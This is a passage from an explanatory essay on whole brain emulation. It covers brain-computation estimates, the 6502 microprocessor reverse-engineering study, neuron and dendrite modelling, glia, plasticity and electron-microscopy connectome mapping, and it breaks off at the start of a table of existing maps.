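Carlsmith compares estimating the brain's computing power to counting the bricks in an old bridge. The count shows how many bricks are enough, but not the fewest that would do. Carlsmith also asks how many bricks would be "equivalent" to a steel bridge, and suggests that the question has no clear answer until someone says what they want to know. The same is true of the computing power "equivalent" to a brain. The comparison also extends to construction. A builder with 100,000 bricks and no plan doesn't know how to make an arch stand up, just as someone with enough computing power may not know how to model a brain.

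Carlsmith's estimates all assume that the right software is available. Creating or training such systems is a separate problem, which the shorter summary calls "a substantial further challenge". Carlsmith also distinguishes the computing power that would be enough for some possible program from the power needed by a program that engineers or a training process could find, and estimates only the first.

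Finding a program can take far more computation than running it. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, takes about 10^10 operations to classify a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. Its developers knew what it was supposed to do, but neuroscientists don't know what task most brain circuits perform, especially away from the senses and muscles. As a result, they often can't tell whether a model of a circuit is good enough.

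### A chip with nothing hidden

Jonas and Kording (2017) used a machine that engineers already understood completely to test whether more data would solve the problem. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, they studied the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console.

An earlier project, Visual6502, had dissolved the chip's casing in hot acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the connections among 3,510 transistors, which act as electrical switches. This gave Jonas and Kording the equivalent of a perfect connectome. A simulator built from it could run old video games, although very slowly. In the simulation, the two researchers could read the state of every transistor at every moment and interfere with any of them.

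Jonas and Kording used three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as stand-ins for an animal's behaviours. They simulated ten seconds of each, treated every change from off to on as a spike, and analysed the results with standard neuroscience methods.

The study had a clear standard for success, which was an engineer's description of the chip as a hierarchy. The chip fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it. The decoded signals control registers, which hold numbers, and an arithmetic unit, which adds them. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors.

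Several of the methods produced misleading results. Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time, as neuroscientists damage parts of a brain, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any of another 1,565 made no difference. But 186 transistors were essential to only one game, so a researcher might have wrongly concluded that some were "Donkey Kong transistors". These transistors carry out simple functions, such as addition, that only one of the games happened to need during the seconds tested.

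The activity of some transistors also varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, much as some neurons respond to particular features of an image. Jonas and Kording knew from the chip's design that none of the transistors they showed as examples had a direct role in setting brightness. When they averaged activity over regions of the chip, they found rhythms that resembled brain waves and differed between regions, but these were by-products of the computation. Pairs of transistors were very weakly correlated, yet a model that treated transistors as independent was bad at predicting the combined activity of 64 of them. Neuroscientists have found the same pattern in neurons and often take it as a clue to how neurons interact.

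Other methods found things that were true but didn't explain much:

- An algorithm sorted transistors into "types" by their connections. Some of the types matched real roles, such as storing a value or inverting a signal, even though the chip has only one physical type of transistor.
- Granger causality tests whether past activity in one region helps to predict later activity in another. It correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations. In *Pitfall* it missed the influence in the other direction.
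- Dimensionality reduction, which summarises the activity of thousands of parts with a few signals, recovered the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory.

Nobody could have worked out from these results that the chip fetches and carries out instructions. The games used many functions at once, so the experiments never isolated any single one. The methods also could not reveal a hierarchy, and nothing in the data marked a particular group of transistors as an adder. Jonas and Kording point out that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained them. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues more generally that the study lacked "not data but a prior theory" of which structures do which jobs. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017) cites the experiment in asking whether researchers should infer the processes behind behaviour from the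 processor at all.

### Is a brain enough like a chip?

The study divided neuroscientists. Jonas told Science News (*What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*) that some people at a workshop loved the idea and others accused the pair of attacking a straw man. Terrence Sejnowski, one of the researchers behind the 4.7-bit estimate, called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Brains vary in their responses and have spare circuits that can take over when others fail. Evolution shaped them over millions of years, whereas a small team designed the 6502. Sejnowski also said that in the brain "the software is the hardware", whereas a chip can run any program.

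Some of these differences make the brain harder to analyse. If spare circuits can take over, removing a part may reveal even less about what it did. Jonas and Kording agree that conclusions about chips don't automatically apply to brains, but they note that the chip should have been easier to analyse because it is deterministic and has few modules.

Sejnowski's point about software is more serious. The instructions for *Donkey Kong* come from outside the processor, so a complete map of its wiring could never reveal the game. A brain stores at least part of what it has learned in its synapses, so a map of them should be more informative. Artificial neural networks are a better comparison because they store what they learn in their connection weights. Researchers can read every weight and signal in such a network, but Carlsmith notes that they still struggle to explain how it performs a complex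 task.

In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster objects that Jonas and Kording left out a promising kind of experiment. Vladimirov and colleagues had stimulated small groups of neurons in larval zebrafish and recorded which others responded. An engineer who did this to the chip could start by controlling one transistor's inputs and watching its output. The engineer could then discover the logic gates by testing a few transistors together, and move on to a circuit the size of an adder. These results, combined with the wiring, might reveal the full hierarchy.

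That seems right for the chip, so the study failed partly because of the particular methods it used. The plan is harder to follow in a brain because each step depends on knowing which parts to group together, and Benster concedes that nobody knows whether the brain has a hierarchy of modules like the chip's. Activity alone can also be misleading. In the zebrafish work, the researchers destroyed cells in an area they thought was important for swimming, and the fish swam more often.

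The study is therefore weak evidence that brains will resist explanation, but much better evidence that popular methods can produce plausible, brain-like results without revealing how the system works, even with complete data.

### Does hardware set the pace?

The best-known case for relying on hardware comes from AI forecasting. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Moravec (1998) argued that AI improves about as fast as the computers available to its researchers, and expected cheap computers to be powerful enough for human-level AI in the 2020s. Chess seemed to support the approach. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec noted that machines reached world champion level when their specialised processing power was about 1/30 of the estimate for a human brain, and thought it plausible that Garry Kasparov could apply about that share of his brain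 to chess.

The economist Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, replied that Moravec had picked favourable examples. Progress had followed computing speed in chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. But many AI researchers avoided those fields because they seemed limited by computing power, and worked on problems that seemed limited by how much a program knew. Moravec answered that human intuition needs fast machines as well as "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". Hanson then asked whether faster hardware would speed up the gathering of that knowledge. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous machines, but maintained that under the conditions of 1998 "computer power is the pacing factor for AI".

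In Moravec's own toy model, progress depends on trial and error as well as hardware. The model starts with 1,000 researchers, each with a computer that performs 100 million instructions per second. It assumes that human-level AI needs a million times as much computing power and that the price of computing halves every year, so the researchers succeed in year 20. Keeping only ten of them and giving each a $10 million machine would make the hardware ready by year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error by then.

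Kurzweil, who made similar forecasts, also recognised the problem and devoted a chapter of a 2005 book to software. So neither forecaster thought powerful machines would be enough by themselves.

No faithful model of a worm or an insect brain exists, although today's computers should be powerful enough to run one. At the 4 million FLOP/s per neuron that Zanichelli and colleagues allow for a five-compartment mouse neuron, the 302 neurons of the worm C. elegans would need about 10^9 FLOP/s, far less than a smartphone can do. According to Schons, an ordinary modern laptop can comfortably run models of insect-scale brains. If computing power were the main obstacle, researchers would have reproduced these small nervous systems long ago.

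### Training as a source of software

Machine learning is a better reason to take hardware seriously. As Carlsmith puts it, training turns computing power and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to write. A developer chooses a network and a measure of error, and with enough examples and computing power, the training program can adjust the network's weights until the error is low.

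For task performance, this has worked very well. Schons wrote in October 2025 that large language models had surpassed humans in many cognitive tasks. As of late 2026, AI systems routinely write code within an hour to solve a complex software problem described in English, which is one of Carlsmith's examples of what a brain can do. On this point Moravec looks more right than Hanson's objection suggested. Much of the accumulated knowledge that AI needed was already on the internet as text, and large computers could extract it.

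But this success involved almost no progress on modelling the brain. The networks learned from text and other records of what people produce, and their internal structure has little in common with brain tissue. They are closer to the task-functional models that Carlsmith's estimates cover than to functional models of a brain. A language model could match every human skill without containing any of the brain's 60 to 600 terabytes of synaptic strengths.

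Researchers also train some brain models. Zanichelli and colleagues describe new simulation software that can calculate how a small change in each parameter would alter the model's error, a calculation AI developers use to train their networks. More computing power makes this kind of fitting faster, but finding enough data is difficult. When Beniaguev and colleagues trained a network to imitate a cortical neuron, they used a detailed computer model of the cell to generate as many examples as they wanted. No such source exists for whole brains, so the data have to come from living animals and preserved tissue, and only a few thousand laboratories produce such data.

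A model could fit the recordings perfectly and still have the wrong mechanism, because different sets of parameters can produce the same activity. Zanichelli and colleagues call current models "severely data-constrained" and say that researchers will need to stimulate or silence chosen neurons to narrow the possibilities.

### Copying without understanding

Whole brain emulation might not require an explanation. Sandberg and Bostrom argued that builders could copy the brain's parts, connections and local rules and let the larger behaviour emerge. The chip study partly supports this, because the Visual6502 simulator ran the games using only the wiring and the behaviour of individual transistors, without a description of larger components such as adders.

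Jonas and Kording had a working duplicate of the chip from the start, but they couldn't get an explanation of the chip from it. An article in Communications of the ACM took the experiment to mean that "we are far from duplicating the brain with electronics". That may be true, but the experiment doesn't show it. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) separates duplication from explanation by defining reverse engineering as summarising a system faithfully in a few bits, so storing a simulation of the whole system doesn't count.

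Copying still requires knowing what to copy. The Visual6502 team knew before they started that a transistor has three terminals and always gives the same output for the same input. The photographs didn't capture one layer of the chip, so the team used their knowledge of electronics to infer another 1,018 transistors from the layout of the circuit.

Neuroscientists have no comparable specification for neurons. The human brain has hundreds of neuron types, and their responses are partly random. Jonas and Kording point out that no existing technique can both reconstruct the wiring and determine the neurotransmitter, ion channels and electrical response at every synapse. A team copying a brain would have to choose which of these properties to measure without knowing in advance which ones affect behaviour.

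Builders could try to avoid deciding which details to leave out by copying everything, but the hardware would then be out of reach. Simulating individual molecules would take 10^43 FLOP/s by Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate. The low estimates apply only if the builders already know which details they can ignore.

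## Which parts of the biology must a complete model capture?

Nobody yet has a definite list of the biological details a complete model must capture. Zanichelli and colleagues call the choice of details a central, unresolved question, and say researchers know little about the importance of gap junctions, particular proteins, glia and neuromodulators. No complete working model of a brain exists, so researchers cannot remove one mechanism at a time and see when the behaviour changes. The available evidence comes instead from living animals, slices of tissue and models of single cells.

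### The argument from signals

Under Carlsmith's mechanistic method, a modeller can ignore a cell's internal chemistry as long as the model sends the right signals in response to any input. A neuron contains roughly a billion protein molecules but sends perhaps one spike a second, so the model could leave out an enormous amount of detail.

The argument is sound, but it justifies fewer simplifications than it seems to. "Any input" includes the cell's whole history. A protein that has no effect on today's spikes may change how the cell responds next week, so the model needs some variable to represent it. Cells also send signals other than spikes, and the model has to include those too.

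A small number of signals doesn't guarantee a simple calculation. Several experts told Carlsmith that a neuron's limited input and output suggest a fairly simple relation between them. But the 240-digit number RSA-240 takes only about 800 bits to write down, and finding its prime factors took about 900 years of processor time. A neuron may receive 10,000 to 100,000 bits every second. We can't determine how much calculation happens inside a cell by counting the bits that enter and leave it, though nobody thinks neurons factor large numbers.

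The biology a model must capture also depends on its purpose. A doctor who wants to test a drug that blocks sodium channels needs a model with sodium channels, even if a simpler model would reproduce a healthy brain's spikes.

### Ion channels

Ion channels largely determine when a neuron spikes. The neuroscientist Shaul Druckmann told Carlsmith that there are some 200 to 300 types of ion channel, and that a neuron can have a few dozen of these types.

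The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron replaces all the ion channels with one leak and one threshold, which is too simple for much of the cortex. Given a steady current, it spikes at a constant rate, whereas the most common excitatory cells in the cortex fire quickly at first and then slow down. Modellers can reproduce this slowing with little extra computation by adding a second variable that rises after each spike and makes the next one harder to trigger. In 2005 Brette and Gerstner compared a model of this kind with a detailed one with realistic channels, and it predicted 96% of the detailed model's spikes to within 2 ms.

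A simple replacement can still fail outside the conditions it was tested under. About 30 neurons in the stomachs of crabs and their relatives generate rhythms that control the stomach muscles. Models with one compartment per neuron reproduce those rhythms well. But Eve Marder, an expert on this circuit, told Carlsmith that the real cells' mechanisms also allow smooth transitions between modes of operation, which most models can't reproduce.

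Researchers can measure human ion channels, but only in small samples. Surgeons treating epilepsy or tumours sometimes remove pieces of cortex, and laboratories can keep slices alive long enough to record from single cells. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025) reviews models based on data from this tissue. H-channels, which oppose changes in voltage, have stronger effects in cells in layers 2 and 3 of the human cortex than in the same cells in mice. In a model of one human neuron, including these channels helped rhythms of roughly 4 to 8 cycles per second travel from the dendrites to the cell body.

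The tissue comes from patients, so it may not be typical. *Distinctive biophysical features of human cell-types*, a 2023 review, reports that the shapes of the cells were unrelated to the cause, severity or duration of the patients' epilepsy. This is reassuring about the cells' shapes, but it isn't evidence about their ion channels.

### Dendrites

Point neurons add up their inputs as if dendrites were plain wires. In a real dendrite, inputs that arrive together on the same branch can have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. NMDA receptors, which respond to the neurotransmitter glutamate, cause much of this. They pass a large current only if the voltage around them is already raised, so an active synapse can increase the effect of those nearby. If enough neighbouring synapses are active together, they can set off a local surge in voltage called an NMDA spike.

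Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, tested how large an artificial network must be to imitate one neuron. They used a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell, the main excitatory cell type of the cortex, from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. The model had a realistic tree of dendrites, 12 types of ion channel and almost 1,300 synapses. They fed it random spikes at rates that varied over time, then trained networks to predict, for every millisecond, whether the cell would spike and the voltage at its cell body. They tested the networks on input that was not in the training data.

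| Target | Network that fitted well | Spike prediction (AUC) | Typical voltage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire neuron | 1 hidden unit | 0.997 | 1.23 mV |
| Pyramidal cell | 7 layers, 128 channels each | 0.991 | 0.71 mV |
| Pyramidal cell without NMDA receptors | 1 layer, 128 units | 0.991 | 0.58 mV |

AUC is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random millisecond with a spike than to a random millisecond without one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The seven-layer network also explained 94.6% of the variation in the cell's voltage. *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), the version published in the journal *Neuron*, gives the required depth as five to eight layers.

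Without NMDA receptors, one layer was enough, so these receptors account for most of the difficulty. Removing them also left synapses on the most distant dendrites with almost no influence on the cell's spikes.

The AUC values make spike prediction look more accurate than it is, because most milliseconds contain no spike. In the integrate-and-fire test, Beniaguev and colleagues set the detection threshold to give false alarms in 0.2% of the silent milliseconds. That is about two false alarms per second, almost as many as the neuron's 2.1 real spikes per second. Many of the false alarms were probably real spikes predicted at slightly the wrong time, since the predicted spikes clustered within about 10 ms of real ones.

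Seven layers is only an upper bound, and since the target was a model, the study can't reveal anything that model left out. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a more direct test, which is to teach a living pyramidal cell a task that needs a deep network, such as recognising handwritten digits. Paul Christiano was very sceptical that a single cell could do it.

Simpler models do well by looser standards. In 2003 Poirazi and colleagues found that a two-layer network explained 94% of the variance in another detailed pyramidal cell model, compared with 82% for a one-layer network. In 2018 Ujfalussy and colleagues predicted a cell's voltage with over 90% accuracy by modeling its whole dendritic tree as a single nonlinear function, using inputs like those in a living animal. These results don't contradict the seven-layer finding, because the cells, inputs and required precision all differed. Nobody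 can record all of a neuron's inputs in a living animal, so it isn't clear how often a brain produces the input patterns that only the deeper network handles well.

Once researchers know what a dendrite computes, they may be able to replace it in a model with a line of arithmetic. For example, the dendrites and cell body of a locust neuron that helps the insect avoid collisions appear to carry out a logarithm, a multiplication and an addition, which a program could do directly.

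### Human dendrites

Rodent cells are an imperfect guide to human cells. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*, a 2026 review, gives the lengths in the first row of the table below. Eyal and colleagues modelled how many NMDA spikes could occur at once in separate parts of a cell without making it fire (*Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons*, 2018). The last two rows come from recordings that Shapira and colleagues describe.

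| Pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3 | Human | Rodent |
|---|---|---|
| Total length of dendrites | 11.6 mm | 5.5 mm |
| Independent NMDA spikes (model) | about 25 | 14 |
| Speed of synaptic signals in dendrites | 0.9 m/s | 0.7 m/s |
| Fastest input changes that spikes can follow | 400–600 Hz | 100–200 Hz |

In 2020, Gidon and colleagues recorded from the dendrites and cell bodies of human neurons and also found that some dendrites produce a kind of spike researchers had not seen before. These spikes were largest when the input only just reached the threshold, and smaller when it was stronger. In their model, a dendrite with this property responded to either of two inputs but not to both together. This is the "exclusive or" (XOR) operation, which a simple point neuron can't perform.

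Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex* (2025), tried to put a number on the difference between species. Instead of looking for the smallest network that fits each cell, they trained networks of one fixed size and measured how badly they did. Hugging Face's *FCI neuron TCNs*, the data page for the 2026 version of the study, gives the formula for the resulting Functional Complexity Index:

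FCI = log10(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / log10(1000 × (1 − 0.9))

The denominator equals 2, so a cell that the network predicts with an AUC of 0.9 scores 1, and an easier cell with an AUC of 0.99 scores 0.5. Human cells scored significantly higher than rat cells, mainly because they have more dendritic membrane, a different branching pattern, and denser, more strongly nonlinear NMDA receptors.

A cell that is harder to imitate doesn't necessarily do more useful work. Carlsmith points out that a hurricane can't do what a supercomputer does, even though predicting the hurricane may take one. Shapira and colleagues also note that it is uncertain whether all human neurons produce NMDA spikes. Still, the comparison between human and rat neurons is a good reason not to fill a human brain model with parameters measured in rats.

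### How close is close enough?

Neurons respond somewhat differently each time an experimenter repeats the same stimulus, so no model can predict every spike. Researchers therefore often compare a model's errors with the cell's own variation from trial to trial. In 2014, Naud and colleagues injected fluctuating currents into layer 5 cells and found that a two-compartment model matched about 50% of the spikes. The score rose to 72% after they divided by the cells' own reliability, which implies that two runs of the same cell matched each other only about 70% of the time. A score of 100% would mean that the model matched the cell's spikes as well as another run of the same cell did. Keat and colleagues came close to that in 2001 when they modeled the responses of cells in the early visual system to a flickering light.

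Sandberg and Bostrom's softer standard for emulation, that errors be smaller than the brain's noise, rests on the same idea. But Romain Brette argued in 2015 that much of what looks like noise may reflect unmeasured changes in the state of the neuron or its network. For example, if a cell responded differently when the animal was hungry and nobody recorded hunger, the difference would count as noise, and a model that ignored it would still meet the standard.

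An average score can also hide the errors that matter most. The neuroscientist Stephen Baccus gave Carlsmith the example of a model that predicts a visual response well overall but misses a tiger hiding in the bushes. Errors as small as a cell's noise can still distort the result if many cells share them. When a brain averages over 10,000 cells, independent noise falls a hundredfold, but averaging doesn't reduce the error if the model makes every cell fire slightly too often.

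Neuroscientists also disagree about whether a model must match each spike or only the firing rate. Izhikevich and Edelman altered a single spike in a large simulated network, and the network's whole firing pattern changed within half a second. Real brains work despite noise that constantly shifts the timing of spikes, which suggests that exact timing often doesn't matter. Yet neurons in an owl's auditory system respond to differences in sounds' arrival times of less than 10 millionths of a second. A sensible standard would therefore have to vary by circuit.

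### Synaptic strength and random release

Synaptic strength is hard to summarise by cell type. In 2022, Campagnola and colleagues recorded from connected pairs of neurons in mouse cortex and human surgical tissue, and found that strength varied greatly even among connections between the same two classes of cell. A modeller who knows only the classes can assign a plausible average, but not the right value for any particular synapse. Electron microscope images of preserved human tissue provide an indirect measure of strength, because larger synapses tend to be stronger.

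Transmission is also partly random. When a spike reaches a release site, the chance that the site releases neurotransmitter ranges from less than 10% to more than 90%. Suppose a connection has five release sites, each with a 40% chance of release, and each release raises the receiving cell's voltage by 0.5 mV. The average effect is 5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 1 mV. If the receiving cell is 1.2 mV below its threshold, a model with a fixed weight of 1 mV will never make it spike, but the real connection will whenever three or more sites release, which happens 32% of the time.

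A program can reproduce this randomness by drawing a random number for each arriving spike, and most network models leave it out. Erik De Schutter, who builds detailed neuron models, told Carlsmith it was an open question whether the brain controls the randomness in more complicated ways.

### Gap junctions and electric fields

Gap junctions carry current both ways between two cells within a fraction of a millisecond. In 2013 Trenholm and colleagues found a network of motion-sensitive cells, joined by gap junctions, in the mouse retina. A moving object travels some distance while the eye is still processing it, so the retina's response should lag further behind a fast object than a slow one. But the joined cells registered the object's leading edge at nearly the same place whatever its speed.

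A model can represent a gap junction with one term, a current proportional to the voltage difference between the two cells it connects. Finding the junctions is harder, because they are difficult to see in the electron microscope images that most wiring diagrams are based on.

Active neurons also create weak electric fields that affect the cells around them. In 2019, Chiang and colleagues cut a slice of hippocampus in two, severing every synapse and gap junction between the pieces. Slow waves of activity still crossed the cut, and they stopped when the researchers cancelled the electric field. This is strong evidence for the effect in a dish, but its role in a living brain is much less certain. The fields typically shift a neuron's voltage by less than 0.5 mV, while the difference between rest and threshold is about 15 mV, and constant synaptic input may mask such a small shift. One field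 value per small region would probably be enough for a model.

### Neuromodulators and neuropeptides

Neuromodulators such as dopamine change how whole groups of cells respond. Many are neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that can drift hundreds of micrometres and last for minutes. Cells release them sparingly, and at one kind of nerve ending it may take about 400 spikes to release a single packet.

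Male meadow voles don't normally form lasting bonds with a mate. In 2004 Lim and colleagues used a virus to add receptors for vasopressin, a neuropeptide, to part of the males' forebrain, and the treated males came to prefer a familiar partner. Because the virus added receptors rather than changing connections, a wiring diagram alone probably wouldn't show the difference.

A model could represent each of these chemicals by its concentration in each region, and use that to adjust the thresholds and synaptic weights of every cell with a receptor for it. This adds little computation, but it requires knowing what each chemical does to each type of cell. Gene activity in human tissue shows which cells make which peptides and receptors, but not how concentrations change from moment to moment. Zanichelli and colleagues describe tracking these changes at scale as even harder than recording spikes.

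### Glia

At least some glia influence behaviour as well as supporting neurons, and the brain has about as many glia as neurons. Neuroscientists long believed that glia outnumbered neurons ten to one and mostly kept them alive.

The best evidence comes from larval zebrafish in a virtual reality tank. In 2019 Mu and colleagues kept the scenery still when the fish tried to swim, so the fish seemed to be getting nowhere. After tens of seconds the fish gave up for a while. Recordings from across the brain showed that certain neurons fired at each failed attempt, while calcium built up in star-shaped glia called astrocytes, effectively serving as a count of the failures. When the researchers disabled these astrocytes, the fish were much less likely to give up, and when the researchers activated the astrocytes artificially, the fish stopped swimming.

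A single slow variable that rises with each failure and suppresses swimming once it passes some level might reproduce the zebrafish result. Other glia may be harder to summarise. Human astrocytes are about three times as wide as those of rodents, and one may contact around two million synapses. But a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron, which Carlsmith takes as a sign that neurons do most of the signalling. Anthony Zador, another expert in that survey, thought glia were important for understanding disease but not for the brain's computing. The zebrafish result is hard to reconcile with that view, at least for fish.

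### Plasticity

Everything described so far can change with experience, and the changes happen at very different speeds.

| Change | Timescale |
|---|---|
| A synapse weakens or strengthens briefly after recent use | Hundreds of milliseconds to seconds |
| The order of spikes on the two sides changes a synapse's strength | Depends on gaps of a few milliseconds, but can last much longer |
| Neuromodulators trigger chemical reactions inside a cell | Seconds or longer |
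| Activity switches genes on | Minutes |
| Adult mice lose 26% of their dendritic spines and form 19% new ones in one cortical area | 18 months |

Nabavi and colleagues showed in 2014 that changing synapses can switch a memory off and on. They used light to activate inputs to a rat's amygdala, a region involved in fear, and paired the light with a shock until the rat feared the light. They then removed the fear with a pattern of stimulation that weakens synapses, and brought it back with one that strengthens them.

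A frozen model, with fixed weights, could still do many things the original brain had learned, such as tying shoes. It might also hold a phone number in mind through continuing activity, but it would lose the number once that activity died away. The best-known human comparison is Henry Molaison, who lost most of both hippocampi in an operation in 1953 and could no longer form lasting memories of events. Even Molaison could learn new motor skills, which a frozen model could not.

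Adding plasticity is risky because an error in the learning rule, unlike a small error in a fixed weight, can grow for as long as the model runs and may eventually overwrite what the weights stored. The simplest rules raise or lower one number per synapse according to the activity of the two neurons it connects. Such a synapse either changes easily and soon loses old memories, or resists change and learns slowly. Benna and Fusi proposed in 2016 that each synapse has several linked variables that change at different speeds, and Kaplanis and colleagues later found that artificial agents with synapses of this kind forgot less.

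Nobody knows which learning rules the human brain uses. Researchers can reliably make synapses in a dish change in response to the order of spikes, but direct evidence that this happens in living animals is limited. Brain tissue removed during surgery doesn't survive long enough to show changes over months. A scan of a preserved brain would record the results of learning but not the rules that produced them.

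### Cell types

Modellers could save a great deal of measurement by giving each cell type one set of parameters instead of measuring 86 billion neurons separately. For the main human atlas, published in 2023, Siletti and colleagues sorted more than three million cell nuclei by gene activity. The nuclei came from about 100 places in the brains of three donors. They found 461 clusters of cells, which they divided into 3,313 subclusters. Both counts include glia.

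These counts of cell types aren't final, because more samples or different settings would change the number of clusters. Cells with similar gene activity can also differ in their electrical behaviour and connections. This work can be done on human tissue because gene activity survives in donated brains.

A model can't safely leave out a type of neuron just because it is rare. A human brain has only about 70,000 neurons that make the neuropeptide hypocretin, fewer than one in a million. Thannickal and colleagues reported in 2000 that people with narcolepsy, who fall asleep suddenly during the day, had lost 85% to 95% of these neurons. A model could omit all of them and still meet the "minimal brain emulation" standard of 95% of neurons.

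### Hormones and the rest of the body

Hormones reach the brain through the blood and can alter its structure quickly. Woolley and colleagues found in 1990 that the density of dendritic spines in part of the hippocampus of female rats fell by about 30% within a day as hormone levels changed over the reproductive cycle.

A complete model must also include signals from other organs, because these can affect behavior. In 2023 Hsueh and colleagues used light to raise the heart rate of mice to as high as 900 beats per minute. The mice became more anxious, but only in risky surroundings, and silencing a brain region that receives signals from the heart reduced the effect.

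Hormones are among the easiest parts of the biology to include. A blood test measures their levels in a living person, and a single level for each hormone may be enough for the whole brain, although each type of cell responds differently. Modelling the body takes more work, because the simulated body has to send back realistic sensations whenever the brain moves it. Zanichelli and colleagues leave open whether a faithful emulation needs the entire body and nervous system.

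### Start simple or start detailed?

Experts disagree about what to assume while the evidence is incomplete. Some start with a simple model and add a mechanism only when the model fails without it. Carlsmith gives Markus Meister, who studies the retina, as an example. Zador believes that simple integrate-and-fire neurons, or something like them, capture what a neuron contributes to the brain's information processing.

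Others start with the full biophysics and want proof before they remove anything. Stephen Larson, who works on a project to simulate a worm, argued that researchers should plan for the worst case until they know how much they can simplify. De Schutter argued that evolution works by adding complexity, and that scientists must study the detailed mechanisms to find out which they can simplify.

The success of AI gives some support for starting with simple models. Artificial neural networks perform complex tasks with units that only add up their inputs and apply one nonlinear function, and engineers can often swap that function for another with little loss of performance. But this shows only that simple units can perform tasks, not that they can reproduce a brain. The circuits that simple models have explained may also be easier to model than the rest.

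Modellers have to guess or fit most of the parameters in a detailed model, so a good match to the data is little evidence about which details matter. Carlsmith reports that many experts said opinions on this question, sometimes including their own, came partly from gut feeling, training or a wish for one's own research to matter.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they are partly answering different questions. Someone can expect a simple model to be enough in the end and still think detailed research is the way to find it. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend a "detail-first" strategy in worms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies, with activity, wiring and molecular data all measured in the same animal. That seems the better plan for small brains. If a detailed model works, researchers can remove parts to find out which ones it needs, whereas a simple model that fails may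 give little clue which of a dozen missing mechanisms to add. But a mechanism that makes no difference in a fly could still matter in a person, so some of these tests would have to be repeated with human cells.

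## How much of any brain's wiring has been mapped?

Researchers have mapped the complete wiring of a few small animals, up to the size of a fruit fly, but less than 1% of the wiring of any mammal's brain. A first draft of a young zebrafish's wiring map appeared in 2026. Wiring maps are further along than most of the other data a detailed model needs, partly because researchers can make them from preserved brains, which can be imaged for years without the movement, fatigue and change that occur in living ones.

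### From tissue to wiring diagram

Almost every existing connectome comes from electron microscopy, and the steps are much the same for any animal.

1. Technicians fix the brain with chemicals that stop it decaying, then stain it with heavy metals so that cell membranes show up under the microscope.
2. They cut the brain into slices, often only tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre, or nm, is a millionth of a millimetre), and photograph every slice.
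3. Software lines up the photographs into a three-dimensional volume and traces each cell from one slice to the next.
4. People look through the traced cells and correct the software's errors, which is called proofreading.
5. Other software finds the synapses and works out which cells each one connects.

The images have to be very detailed. In a fly, the gap at a synapse is about 10 to 20 nm wide, and the thinnest branches of a neuron are less than 200 nm across. Each point in a typical 3D image therefore represents a cube of tissue about 10 nm on a side. An ordinary light microscope can't separate details less than about 200 nm apart.

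Laboratories slice brain tissue in different ways. One team cut a female fly's brain and nerve cord into 7,010 slices, each 45 nm thick, and collected them on a tape that ran through the microscope. The resulting map appeared in *Nature* in June 2026 as *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*. Another team cut a male fly's nervous system into 66 pieces, then repeatedly scanned the surface of each piece and shaved off a layer about one ten-thousandth the width of a human hair. The work took seven electron microscopes a year, according to UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*.

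One common tracing program, called a flood-filling network, starts from a single point inside a cell and spreads to every other point it classifies as part of the same cell. It can split one neuron into several fragments or merge two neurons into one, and a single merge gives a neuron all the connections of another cell. Even very rare errors add up in a long cell. An axon 1 centimetre long that runs straight through a stack of 45 nm slices crosses about 220,000 of them, so a program that followed it correctly from one slice to the next 99.999% of the time would still make about two mistakes.

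Proofreading takes most of the human work, and it is much harder in mammals. Schons puts the time at 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is larger and has many more branches.

Proofreading the neurons doesn't guarantee a full list of their connections. In the female brain-and-cord map, 87% of the synapses the software marked were real, and the software found 78% of the real ones. The team could assign the sending side of a synapse to an identified cell 74% of the time, but the receiving side only 23% of the time, probably because so many receiving sites are on tiny branches that the software had split off from their neurons. Only 18% of the synapses had an identified cell on both sides. The missing synapses may not distort the overall pattern much, because the relative strengths of connections between cell types agreed well with those in other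 fly maps. But the synapse counts greatly understate the number of connections.

### What the images leave out

Electron microscope images show very little of the brain's chemistry. They don't reveal which receptors a synapse has, which ion channels are in a membrane, or most of the proteins that distinguish one cell type from another. Software can guess a synapse's neurotransmitter from the appearance of its sending side, and the brain-and-cord map includes such guesses for eight transmitters. Most of them agreed with earlier predictions, which is encouraging but weaker evidence than measuring the chemical directly.

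For a modeller, the result is essentially a large table of numbers. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) describes it as a matrix in which the entry A_ij is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i. If the transmitters are known, each entry can also have a plus sign for excitation or a minus sign for inhibition. The matrix doesn't include how much current each synapse passes, how long the signal takes to arrive, or how the receiving neuron responds to it. Information about the ion channels, neuromodulators and learning rules described in the previous section has to come from other experiments.

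### The maps that exist

The table lists the main maps as of late 2026. The synapse counts come from different detection programs, so small differences between counts don't mean much.

| Map | Share of brain | Neurons | Synapses | Proofreading |
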